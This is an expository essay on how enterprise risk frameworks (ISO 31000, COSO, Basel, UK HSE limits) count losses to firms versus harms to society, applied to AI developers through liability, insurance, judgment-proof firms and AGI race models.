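# Losses to the Firm and Harms to Society in Enterprise Risk Frameworks

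## What enterprise risk frameworks do and whose losses they count

Enterprise risk management (ERM) is a company-wide process for identifying, rating, treating and reporting whatever could affect an organization's objectives. Banks, manufacturers, hospitals and government departments all use some version of it. Most companies rate an event by the losses it would cause them, such as fines, write-downs, lost business and a damaged reputation. The same event may do far more harm to other people, and regulators, human rights bodies, accountants and standards writers have spent decades trying to get that harm included in the process. AI developers are a hard case because the worst harms their products could enable would fall mostly on people with no connection to the developer.

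Suppose an AI company releases a new model, and a criminal group uses it to find a flaw in the control software of a regional electricity grid and write code that exploits it. The grid goes down for four days in January. Some people who depend on electric heating or home medical equipment die. Transformers burn out, food and vaccines spoil, factories stop, shops close and hourly workers lose their pay.

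The developer also incurs losses. Its engineers drop other work to find out what the criminals did with the model, its lawyers prepare for lawsuits, a regulator opens an inquiry, two large customers put off renewing their contracts, and the board delays the next release. Together these might cost the developer hundreds of millions of dollars. That total excludes the deaths and lost wages among people who depend on the grid. They bear those losses themselves unless something, such as a court judgment, shifts part of them to the developer.

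Economists call such losses externalities. An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. For example, if a volunteer had used the same model to find and report the flaw first, everyone on the grid would have benefited without paying the developer. Most people on the grid are also third parties, meaning that the developer can harm them even though they don't own it, work for it or trade with it. The utility might not be a third party, because it would be a customer if it paid for the developer's model to answer billing questions. The developer would then have a commercial reason to worry about the utility that does not extend to the households the utility supplies.

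### The risk management cycle

Accounts of ERM slice the work up differently. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) is the professional body for the people who check a company's controls from inside. The IIA's *Statements of Position*, which it updated in July 2026, list five kinds of activity: identify, assess, manage, monitor and report. ISO 31000, the general risk guideline of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), puts a step for objectives and criteria in front of these. Its current edition is *Risk management* (2018), and it consists of advice, so a company can take as much of it as it likes. For the AI company, one turn of the cycle might go like this:

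1. The board sets objectives. Say it wants to double revenue, ship two models a year and keep the confidence of large business customers. It also decides how much risk it will accept along the way (its risk appetite) and how staff should judge whether a risk is significant. According to ISO (2018), those criteria should reflect the organization's "values, objectives and resources".
2. Staff identify what could help or hinder the objectives. Somebody on the security team writes down "criminal use of a released model against critical infrastructure".
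3. They rate it. That means estimating how likely it is and how bad it would be, usually in bands on a severity scale, and comparing the result with the criteria. ISO concedes that highly uncertain events are difficult to quantify and that this can be a problem when the consequences are severe, which is exactly the situation here.
4. They choose a treatment. The company could hold back the release, train the model to refuse certain requests, screen its users, buy insurance, or knowingly keep the risk. All of these are legitimate options in ISO 31000. They are far from equivalent for the people on the grid: liability insurance protects the company's finances, and may help victims collect, but leaves the grid as easy to attack as before.
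5. They monitor the risk and the treatment, for example by checking that the model's refusals still hold up against new tricks.
6. They report to senior management and the board.

In practice the steps overlap and repeat.

Most companies keep the results in a risk register, a table that lists each risk's cause, likelihood, severity, treatment and current status. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends registers for cybersecurity and explains the value of combining risk measures from individual systems across the whole enterprise. Combining them requires a common measure, and the most convenient one for a company is the effect on its own finances.

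Each row normally has a risk owner, ISO's term for the person with the accountability and authority to manage that risk. For the grid attack, it might be the head of model security. The risk owner answers to the company's own managers. ISO advises companies to consult "appropriate" outside stakeholders at every step, but the company decides who is appropriate, and an AI developer seems unlikely to consult households three states away.

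The IIA's three lines model, as Mims (2026) summarizes it in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, divides responsibility for risk among three groups. Operating managers, the first line, own the risks their work creates and run the controls. Risk and compliance staff, the second, supply expertise, monitoring and challenge. Internal auditors, the third, check the whole arrangement, report to the board and take no part in management decisions. The risk commentator Norman Marks complains in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* that the 2026 wording would let finance, information security and much of senior management into the second line, and he doubts that the model changes any decision a board makes. A different worry, for outsiders, is that all three lines serve the same objectives. An earlier IIA position paper named the public among an organization's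 possible stakeholders, but it asked the board to align the organization with stakeholders' "prioritized interests", a phrase that does not itself give the public high priority.

### Two definitions of risk

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are the organization's, since the guideline is about "risk faced by organizations". It also defines a consequence as the "outcome of an event affecting objectives", a definition that is quoted less often but matters about as much. On a literal reading, a death on the grid that affected none of the developer's objectives would not be a consequence, so nobody would have to rate it.

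A company can widen its objectives, though. If the board adopts "our models do not contribute to loss of life" as an objective, then the deaths affect an objective directly, and staff have to rate them even if no court or customer ever reacts. ISO allows this. Its 2009 risk vocabulary, quoted in InterPARES Trust's *ISO 73, 2009*, gave financial, health and safety, and environmental goals as examples of what objectives might cover. The matching note in the 2018 guideline omits these examples. Under the 2018 text, decisions about a risk should also take account of "actual and perceived consequences to external and internal stakeholders", and the case for a treatment should be broader than economics. But companies are to choose treatments according to their own objectives, criteria and resources. A company that keeps its objectives narrow can therefore rate the blackout by its legal bills, give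 some thought to how outsiders will see it, and still plausibly say that it follows ISO 31000.

Which losses a framework counts therefore depends largely on whose objectives it serves. *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the UK government's guidance for its own bodies, also treats risk management as a way to meet objectives. An energy ministry whose objective is to maintain the electricity supply would record all the harm from a blackout in its risk register, using the same definition of risk as a firm.

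Product safety engineers define risk differently. *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, which ISO publishes jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is for people who draft safety standards. It defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The definition doesn't mention an organization or its objectives. A manufacturer who follows the guide identifies the likely users and "others affected by the product", estimates the risk to them, and keeps reducing it until it is tolerable, a level that ISO/IEC ties to "the current values of society".

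Makers of medical devices use the same definition under ISO 14971, *Medical devices* (ISO, 2019). The injured person may be the patient, the user or someone else, and the standard does not cover business risk management. BSI (2019), the British standards body, put the two definitions side by side on a training slide for device makers, presumably because people confuse them.

For a developer whose objectives are purely commercial, the two definitions pick out different losses from the same blackout:

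| Loss | As an effect on the developer's objectives | As probability and severity of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people on the grid | Only the damages, fines and lost sales that follow | In full |
| Burnt-out transformers | Only what the utility can recover from the developer | In full |
| Four days' trade at shops that closed | Perhaps nothing | Doubtful |
| The developer's own lost contracts | In full | Not at all |

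A shop that only had to close has suffered no injury or property damage, so its loss may not count as harm under Guide 51's definition. Across a whole region, though, such losses could be the largest category of loss by monetary value.

The definition of harm has other weaknesses. Guide 51 covers intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which it defines as misuse that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Its examples of users are children, elderly people and people with disabilities. Whether sabotage by a criminal gang counts as foreseeable misuse is debatable, though the case for including it grows stronger with each such attack. Society also does not decide alone which risks are tolerable. Guide 51 lists cost effectiveness among the factors, and under ISO 14971 each manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

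The EU's AI Act uses the harm definition of risk. The European Commission's slides *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) contrast it with the uncertainty definition and list the definition of risk among the points on which recent international AI standards do not fit the Act. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared international standards with five AI companies' frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that link dangerous model capabilities to tests and safeguards. They found that the companies tend to leave their definition of risk implicit.

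The uncertainty definition may be open to discussion. A third edition of ISO's *Risk management* has reached the committee-draft stage, and the responsible ISO committee also lists a working group on "societal risk management". The 2018 wording remains current until the new edition is published.

### How outside harm becomes a cost to the firm

Even a purely commercial developer will not ignore the blackout, because some of the harm finds its way back. There are five main channels.

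- Victims can sue. They have to show that the developer owed them a duty, and that its model made a difference even though a criminal stood in between. Courts also refuse whole categories of loss. In *Spartan Steel v Martin*, an English case of 1972, contractors cut the power cable to a factory. The Court of Appeal let the factory recover for the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that batch, and gave it nothing for the batches it could not run while the power was off.
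- Regulators can fine the developer if it broke a rule. The size of the fine depends on the statute, which may set it as a share of turnover or a sum per violation, and need bear little relation to the damage.
- Customers can leave. They are likelier to do so if they fear for themselves, or if a competitor's model is about as good. Most of the people who sat in the dark were never customers and have no business to withdraw.
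- An authority can take away the firm's licence, in industries where a firm needs one. Banks and nuclear plants do. Most software companies don't.
- Legislators can pass new regulation. This may be the most expensive outcome of all for the developer, but it binds competitors as well, so firms that had no part in the attack share the bill.

Every one of these also requires that somebody trace the attack to the model in the first place.

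Suppose, hypothetically, that the chance of such an attack is 1 percent a year, the harm to outsiders would be $30 billion, and the channels together would cost the developer $1 billion. The expected annual loss is then $300 million for outsiders and $10 million for the developer. The $10 million in the developer's risk register is a sound estimate of its own loss. A safeguard that costs $50 million a year and reliably prevents the attack would therefore be well worth buying for society, but not for a developer that counts only its own losses. In general, let *p* be the probability, *H* the harm to outsiders, and *s* the developer's cost as a fraction of that harm. Such a developer will buy a safeguard of cost *c* if *c* < *psH*, while outsiders would want it whenever *c* < *pH*. The developer will turn down safeguards whose cost falls between *psH* and *pH*, even though outsiders would want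 them.

Stricter liability or bigger fines would raise *s*, and for ordinary accidents that may be most of the solution. They don't help when harm never becomes a loss to the firm, either because nobody connects the attack with the model or because the law gives the victims no claim. Their effect is also limited because a company cannot lose more than it has. Beyond that point, *H* can keep growing, from one region's grid to a whole country's, while the figure in the register stays the same. Can a risk process that starts from the firm's own losses represent such harms?

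## Public safety limits and harms larger than the firm (1970s and 1980s)

Safety regulators began rating accidents by their harm to the public before companies adopted ERM. In the 1970s, officials and engineers estimated how many people an accident at a refinery or a reactor might kill and how often, and British regulators later set limits. Those limits did not depend on what an accident would cost the plant's owner.

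### Limits on deaths among the public

Their main tool was a graph, the frequency-fatality (F-N) curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis shows the yearly frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people. A point at 100 deaths and 1 in 10,000 means a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills at least 100 people. The curve never rises from left to right, because an accident that kills 1,000 people also counts as one that kills at least 100. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used such curves to compare reactor accidents with air crashes, dam failures and earthquakes.

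A regulator can turn the graph into a rule by drawing a limit line on it. Britain's line was based on Canvey Island on the Thames, where industrial installations stood close to homes. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, calculated the risk to residents, and its study led to improvements. According to HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. A committee on the transport of dangerous substances then made Canvey the benchmark. The limit was a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 500 people, and it appears in the 1992 revision of HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). The line slopes so that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare, which gives 1 in 50,000 for 5,000 deaths.

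In 2001 HSE proposed to treat a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeded 1 in 5,000 a year. The older line allowed that frequency for 500 or more deaths, and would have allowed 1 in 500 a year for 50 or more. The limits for nuclear sites are lower still. Under the draft 2026 edition of the Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR's) *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, the total chance of accidents that kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually, is unacceptable above 1 in 100,000 a year. Inspectors stop looking for improvements below 1 in 10 million.

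These limits belong to a wider system of three risk bands that HSE published in 1988, after the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor recommended guidelines on tolerable risk. The operator must reduce an intolerable risk "almost irrespective of cost", in the words of HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, or stop the activity. A broadly acceptable risk normally needs no further spending. Between these two bands, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). For one member of the public near a large plant, this middle band runs from a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year down to 1 in a million.

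ALARP requires the operator to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The test deliberately favours safety over cost, and does so more strongly as the risk approaches the intolerable band. It counts harm to people whether or not the operator would ever have to pay for it. For the more serious risks, HSE insists on some requirements "even if to do so would put the employer out of business".

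The cost test can still produce surprisingly small sums. Suppose a chemical site has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 people, which is at the 2001 limit if one extends it with the same slope. A safeguard that halved the chance would prevent an average of 0.005 deaths a year. HSE then valued preventing a death at about £1 million, so the safeguard would be worth £5,000 a year. Even if an inspector demanded ten times that, the operator would have to spend only £50,000 a year. This leaves out injuries, damage and evacuation. According to HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for major hazard sites, judgments of gross disproportion should also reflect the possibility of many people dying at once, so an inspector could ask for much more. But multiplying by a small probability gives a rare disaster a low expected cost, whether a regulator or a firm does the calculation,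 which is one reason to have a fixed limit as well as a cost test.

HSE also used deaths as a proxy for a wider set of harms. In principle, it wanted to add up the lives lost, the emergency response, the lost plant and land, and the shock to social and political life, then weight the total by its probability. It called the result "detriment" and conceded that such a calculation would beg many questions.

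An AI developer that copied this system would have trouble estimating the probabilities. Engineers at a chemical plant have records of how often components fail, but nobody has comparable records of how often criminals succeed with a particular model. If the 2001 line is extended to a disaster that kills 5 million people, the yearly chance would have to be below 1 in 500 million, and it is hard to see how a developer could show that its model meets that limit. HSE warned that its criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations and might not suit even dam failures.

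The question of who sets the limit applies more easily to AI. HSE wrote in 1992 that the final judgment belonged to the people who bear the risk, not to experts alone. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compared AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. In those industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, and companies must show they meet it. At the time of the comparison, AI developers mostly governed themselves.

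Government limits can be contentious too. In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers complained that the nuclear sector had grown too cautious without meaningful gains in safety. They promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the first time.

### Ford's fuel-leak memo

To weigh precautions against deaths in monetary terms, an analyst must put a price on a death. The most notorious example is a 1973 memo by two Ford employees, *Fatalities Associated with Crash-Induced Fuel Leakage and Fires*. In the popular account, which spread after a 1977 article in *Mother Jones*, Ford calculated that compensating burn victims would cost less than fixing the fuel tank of its small car, the Pinto.

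The memo estimated that preventing certain fuel leaks would avoid 180 deaths, valued at $200,000 each, 180 serious burn injuries at $67,000 each and 2,100 burnt vehicles at $700 each, for a total benefit of $49.5 million. It estimated that the modification would cost $11 for each of 12.5 million cars and light trucks, or about $137 million.

The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected most of the remaining errors about Ford's Pinto memo in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford prepared the memo for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which was considering a new rule on fuel leaks. The calculation dealt with rollovers, whereas the Pinto's notorious fires followed rear-end collisions. It covered all cars on the American market, including other manufacturers' vehicles. The $200,000 value per death came from the agency's estimate of what a traffic death costs society, mostly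 in lost earnings. The memo did not estimate what Ford would pay in lawsuits. Schwartz did not clear Ford entirely, because the company had passed over safer designs for the Pinto partly because of their cost.

The document counted the whole harm, whoever bore it, although people remember it as a company weighing its legal bills against human lives. Its weak point was the low dollar value it put on a life. US policymakers now value a life at around $10 million (Jones, 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*), or roughly $1.4 million in 1973 prices. At that value, the 180 deaths alone come to about $250 million, so the $137 million modification is well worth making.

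### When the harm exceeds the firm's assets

Ford could have paid $49.5 million, but some harms exceed everything a company owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the economist Steven Shavell, analyzes how this affects the precautions a firm takes. A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it is liable for.

Let *x* be what the firm spends on precaution, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, and *L* the loss to everyone. The probability falls as *x* rises, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. Society does best with the *x* that minimises

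*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*.

A firm with assets *A* that is liable for all the harm it causes will instead minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*)min(*L*, *A*),

where min(*L*, *A*) is the smaller of the loss and the assets. If the firm could pay for everything, the two expressions are identical, and self-interest leads it to the right amount of precaution. If it couldn't, it stops spending once another dollar on precaution lowers *p*(*x*)*A* by less than a dollar. That dollar might still have lowered *p*(*x*)*L* by ten.

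A hypothetical developer has $500 billion in assets and a model that could cause a $5 trillion catastrophe. By spending $2 billion a year, it could cut the annual probability of that catastrophe from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent.

| Per year | Society | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the precaution | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected loss with it | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
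| Gain from the precaution | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Cost of the precaution | $2 billion | $2 billion |

Society comes out $3 billion ahead if the developer takes the precaution. The developer would be $1.5 billion worse off, so it declines.

The table assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays whether or not it was careless. Shavell showed that a negligence rule works somewhat better, because a firm that takes proper care then owes nothing. Under negligence, the developer here would still skip the precaution, because it costs $2 billion and the expected damages from skipping it are only $1 billion. It would need assets of more than $1 trillion to take the precaution under negligence, and more than $2 trillion under strict liability.

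Some technology companies have stock market values in that range, but most of that value is investors' expectation of future profit, and it would probably collapse before the victims of a $5 trillion disaster could collect. Managers would also lose their jobs and reputations in a bankruptcy, which gives them a reason for care that the formula leaves out, but that reason doesn't grow with the number of victims.

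Shavell also concluded that judgment-proof firms do too much of the dangerous activity, as well as taking too little care. He added that they have little reason to buy full liability insurance, since much of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

### Liability and insurance for AI developers

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a catastrophe causes more damage than the responsible developer can pay for, the other leading developers should cover the rest. Each would contribute according to its riskiness, which a formula might estimate from computing power, model size and AI revenue. The proposal is based on state insurance guaranty associations, through which insurers pay the claims of a failed competitor.

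Suppose there are five developers with $500 billion each. The developer in the table still stands to lose only its own $500 billion, so its calculation is unchanged. Its four competitors stand to lose $2 trillion between them, which makes the precaution worth $2 billion a year to them. The precaution costs $2 billion and is worth $2.5 billion to the industry as a whole, so the competitors have a reason to press for it or help pay for it. Friedman relies on this kind of pressure and suggests an antitrust exemption to remove doubts about safety agreements between firms.

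Half of the $5 trillion would still go unpaid, and a disaster on that scale would probably also shrink the competitors' assets. American reactor owners have shared liability in a similar way since 1975 under the Price-Anderson Act, but the law caps the total at about $16 billion. The scheme also pays nothing unless a court first finds somebody liable. A court may never do so for diffuse harms such as damage to political institutions, which concern the legal scholar Kolt in *Algorithmic Black Swans*.

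Insurance is the other common proposal. Insurance alone tends to make a firm less careful, because somebody else pays (moral hazard). Insurers counter this by charging riskier clients more, inspecting them, leaving them a share of each loss or refusing to insure them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when this pressure outweighs the moral hazard. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but does not favour insurance everywhere. Trout sees less potential for small risks and for accidents that hurt a firm's own customers, because the market already punishes those, and more for catastrophes that hit outsiders, where firms may be judgment-proof, racing one another, overconfident or expecting a government rescue.

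Insurers can correct overconfidence by charging a developer every year for a disaster its founders may not believe in, but they can't correct for losses above the policy limit. An insurer that has sold $50 billion of cover gains $50 million a year from the precaution in the table, so it has no reason to insist on spending $2 billion on it.

Trout doubts that a suitable insurer will appear on its own and suggests a narrow mandate that would require the few major developers to insure specifically against catastrophic risks. Ideally, they would do this through a specialised mutual that they own together. They could not use a pure captive, which is an insurer owned by the company it insures.

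The general insurance market has been moving away from covering AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, has offered optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion may make a business more careful if it can afford the loss, but otherwise it leaves victims with one less source of compensation.

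Bills in the US Congress have dealt more with who is liable for harm from AI than with whether the liable party could pay. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their systems if the developers publish certain information about those systems. Neither bill, as introduced, would require developers to hold enough money or insurance to cover a catastrophe.

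### Owners who would die too

Shavell's model treats money as the only thing a firm can lose. Some critics of the externality argument object that the worst AI disasters would kill the developers' owners and staff along with everyone else. On this view, the owners and staff would bear part of the harm themselves, so they have no reason to be reckless if they are rational and well informed.

But many catastrophes, such as a regional blackout or a pandemic that killed 1 percent of the population, would leave nearly all of a developer's shareholders alive. The objection is stronger for disasters that could kill everyone, though even then the owners and the public face the same danger for very different rewards, since the public gets no shares. On the figures Jones uses, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 to an average American. A founder who expects to make $10 billion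 might accept that chance, even if they put a far higher price on their own life.

Competition weakens the objection further. Suppose five companies are racing and there is a 10 percent chance that one of them causes a fatal disaster. If one company drops out, the chance might fall to 9 percent, so its owners would be slightly safer but would have given up any hope of winning.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) present a formal model of firms competing to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms,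 they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

The model also has some hopeful results. If one firm can credibly commit to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. When there are few firms, giving each of them more resources can make the outcome safer, because they can invest in both safety and speed. All of this is theory, and it assumes that being first is enormously valuable. A developer that expected to do nearly as well in second place would have much less reason to hurry.

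In *The Suicide Region*, Tan applies similar reasoning to governments. Standard investment theory predicts that investors wait when uncertainty is great, yet the United States and China have accelerated AGI development while acknowledging that it could be catastrophic. Tan models this as a preemption game, in which each side moves early for fear that the other will move first.

The critics may still be right that developers take too little care mainly because they misjudge the danger. If so, better testing and research would achieve more than making developers pay for more of the harm. For example, if the developer in the table had unlimited assets but believed the probabilities were one hundredth of their true values, it would value the precaution at $50 million a year and turn it down.

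## COSO and Basel define loss as loss to the firm (1992 to 2004)

Officials and engineers who worried about explosions and reactor accidents set the safety limits of the 1970s and 1980s. Accountants, auditors and bank supervisors wrote the frameworks that most shaped company risk management. They wanted to protect investors and depositors from false accounts and failing banks, so they defined loss as loss to the firm.

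### From Watergate to internal control

COSO is the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a joint body of five American associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. An appendix to COSO's *Internal control, integrated framework* (1992) describes the events that led to it. Between 1973 and 1976, Watergate investigators found that major corporations had made illegal political donations and bribed foreign officials. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which banned such bribes and required companies to keep accurate books and adequate accounting controls. Bribery mostly hurts people outside the company, such as the citizens of the country whose officials take the money, but Congress addressed it partly by requiring accurate books, which make bribes harder to hide.

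In 1979 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed that managers report publicly on their accounting controls so that investors could judge them better. It withdrew the plan after complaints about its cost and other issues. Business failures and alleged audit failures had brought the subject back to Congress by 1985. That year the five associations set up the Treadway Commission to find out why companies published fraudulent accounts. The commission asked its sponsors to agree on a common idea of internal control, and a task force advised them to write for managers, who run the controls. Meanwhile, American banks and savings institutions were failing in large numbers. A 1991 law required managers of larger banks to report on their controls and auditors to check the reports.

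COSO defined internal control as a process, carried out by the board, managers and staff, that gives "reasonable assurance" that the organization will achieve three kinds of objectives: effective and efficient operations, reliable financial reporting, and compliance with laws and regulations. The operations category includes meeting profit targets and protecting the company's own resources. Outsiders benefit mainly from the compliance category. If a statute limits what a factory may discharge into a river, obeying it is one of the company's objectives, and people downstream are safer.

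### ERM in 2004 and 2017

COSO started work on a broader framework in 2001. Its chairman, John Flaherty, said the project "came about before Enron", according to Accounting Today's *COSO Releases Enterprise Risk Management Framework*. Enron, an energy trader, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts from its investors. That scandal and others led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires managers of public companies to certify their financial controls and auditors to attest to them. Boards therefore had good reason to want a framework by the time COSO published *Enterprise Risk Management* (2004).

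COSO's 2004 framework defines ERM as a process for identifying events that "may affect the entity", keeping risk within the entity's appetite and giving reasonable assurance about "the achievement of entity objectives". Under this definition, as under ISO 31000, harm to a neighbour counts only if it affects the organization's objectives. This holds even though COSO starts from the premise that every organization exists to provide value for its stakeholders, a term that could include neighbours and the general public as well as shareholders.

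COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) replaced this with a looser definition. It defines ERM as the culture, capabilities and practices with which organizations manage risk in "creating, preserving, and realizing value", and risk as the possibility that events will affect the organization's strategy and business objectives. The definition does not specify who should receive the value.

In the revision, COSO also tells boards to check that strategy fits the organization's mission, vision and core values. It notes that a company can carry out a strategy successfully and still compromise its values. A developer that has promised to make AI safe for everyone would therefore have to ask whether its release schedule fits that promise, even if the schedule is profitable.

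### Guidance on social harm and on AI

*Enterprise Risk Management* (2018), by COSO and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), an association of companies, applies the framework to environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. It defines ESG-related risks as those that "may impact an entity", and its examples are of organizations that had experienced such impacts. One example is the collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which killed more than 1,100 workers. Factories in the building supplied over 25 brands. In another example, JBS, the world's largest meat company, lost 31 percent of its equity value after allegations ranging from fraud to slave labour. COSO and WBCSD conclude from such cases that "ESG issues are business issues".

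The guidance did give staff better ways to find these risks. It recommends mapping how the company affects and depends on nature and society, talking to outside stakeholders, and looking further ahead than the usual three-to-five-year plan, which would miss much of the damage from climate change. COSO and WBCSD also say organizations "may want to" define value more broadly than money and consider six kinds of capital, including human and natural capital. Their example is a chart from Sasol, a South African energy and chemicals company, which shows four deaths and 67 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions beside the year's earnings, without converting the deaths or the emissions into money.

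The next step leaves out much of this. To rank an ESG risk against the company's other risks, staff must express its severity as an effect on strategy and business objectives. They might identify a risk that the company could poison a river, then rate it by the clean-up cost, the threat to the company's permit and the customers it might lose. The issues in WBCSD members' sustainability reports often did not match those in their risk disclosures, and members said one reason was the difficulty of expressing ESG risks in monetary terms.

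COSO has taken a similar approach to AI. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) is for organizations that use generative AI in work such as finance, compliance and operations. COSO tells staff to ask how biased output, false output or malicious prompts could prevent the organization from achieving its objectives. It describes bias mainly as a source of legal, regulatory and reputational exposure and of poor decisions that cost the company money. But it also tells companies to limit uses that may be unfair, for example in employment decisions, and one diagram lists social and environmental impacts among the things to manage.

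In this guidance, "third-party risk" means the risk that an AI vendor poses to the company, not the harm that the company might do to third parties. An AI developer could apply the whole guide to its own invoicing without considering what criminals might do with the models it sells. RSM's *COSO issues guidance on GenAI, governance and decision confidence* (2026) describes another COSO paper, published in May 2026, as practical advice on applying the 2017 framework so that it influences decisions.

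### What counts as an operational loss at a bank

Banks have a particular reason to count their own losses. A bank's capital is roughly the amount by which its assets exceed its debts, so losses reduce the owners' money before they endanger depositors. From 1988, international rules required banks to hold capital against loans that might go bad. But Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 because one trader in Singapore had hidden losses of more than £800 million. In 2004, the Basel II agreement added a capital requirement for operational risk, the risk of loss from failures of this kind.

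The current rules are in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*. RWA stands for risk-weighted assets, the figure against which supervisors compare a bank's capital. The Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, cannot make law, so each country writes its own version of the rules. *Operational Risk* (2023), from Canada's bank regulator, OSFI, repeats the definition word for word.

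Basel II defines operational risk as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". The definition includes legal risk, which covers fines, penalties, punitive damages and private settlements. It excludes reputational risk and strategic risk, such as the chance that a new line of business fails. If customers close their accounts after a scandal, the lost profit is not an operational loss, even if it exceeds any fine.

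The Basel Committee sorts losses into seven types. The examples in the middle column are the Committee's, and the last column gives the kind of loss a bank would typically record.

| Event type | Examples | What the bank might record |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Hidden trades, embezzlement, bribes | Money lost or stolen |
| External fraud | Robbery, forgery, hacking | Money lost, cost of repairs |
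| Employment practices and workplace safety | Injuries, discrimination | Compensation to staff |
| Clients, products and business practices | Breach of privacy, market manipulation, money laundering | Refunds, fines, settlements |
| Damage to physical assets | Natural disasters, terrorism, vandalism | Repair or replacement |
| Business disruption and system failures | Software faults, utility outages | Cost of restoring service |
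| Execution, delivery and process management | Data-entry errors, missed deadlines | Cost of putting the error right |

A bank affected by the blackout in the opening example would file it as a utility outage under business disruption and record its own expenses.

The rules on data tell banks to record amounts that affect their own accounts, which limits the definition to the bank's losses, although its wording could also cover losses to outsiders. Gross loss means the loss before any recoveries. It includes write-downs and settlements, legal fees and repairs that result directly from the event, and provisions, which are sums set aside for expected losses. It excludes insurance premiums, routine maintenance contracts and the cost of improving systems afterwards. The bank then subtracts any recoveries, such as insurance payments, and ignores events that cost it less than €20,000. National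 supervisors may raise this threshold to €100,000 for larger banks.

In two of its answers to questions from banks, the Basel Committee applies this definition to events in which several parties lose money. When a data breach exposes customers to fraud, the bank's operational loss includes the customer losses that it "must reimburse". When a contractor's failure causes damage and the contractor pays for it, the bank has no operational loss.

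### How past losses become capital

Basel II offered banks three methods of calculating the capital requirement. The most advanced let them use their own statistical models. In 2017 the Basel Committee replaced all three with one standardised approach, which took effect internationally in 2023. The new approach bases the requirement on the size of the bank's business and its record of losses.

The business indicator (BI) measures size. It adds together figures for interest and dividends, for fees and other services, and for gains or losses on financial assets, each averaged over three years. The bank multiplies the first €1 billion of the BI by 12 percent, the part between €1 billion and €30 billion by 15 percent, and anything above that by 18 percent. The total is the business indicator component (BIC). The Committee's own example is a bank with a BI of €35 billion:

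BIC = (1 × 12%) + (29 × 15%) + (5 × 18%) = €5.37 billion.

The loss component (LC) is 15 times the bank's average annual operational loss over the previous ten years. A formula turns the ratio of the two components into an internal loss multiplier (ILM):

ILM = ln(*e* − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8),

where ln is the natural logarithm and *e* is about 2.718. The required capital is BIC × ILM. If LC equals BIC, the multiplier is exactly 1. A bank with no recorded losses in ten years would have a multiplier of about 0.54, and one with heavy losses would have a multiplier above 1. The multiplier rises more slowly than the losses do.

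Loss history does not affect the requirement for banks with a BI of €1 billion or less, unless their supervisor chooses to include it. Supervisors may also set the multiplier to 1 for every bank in their country. Australia leaves loss history out and Canada includes it, according to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*. Larger banks must publish their yearly losses either way.

### A $10 billion failure and a $300 million settlement

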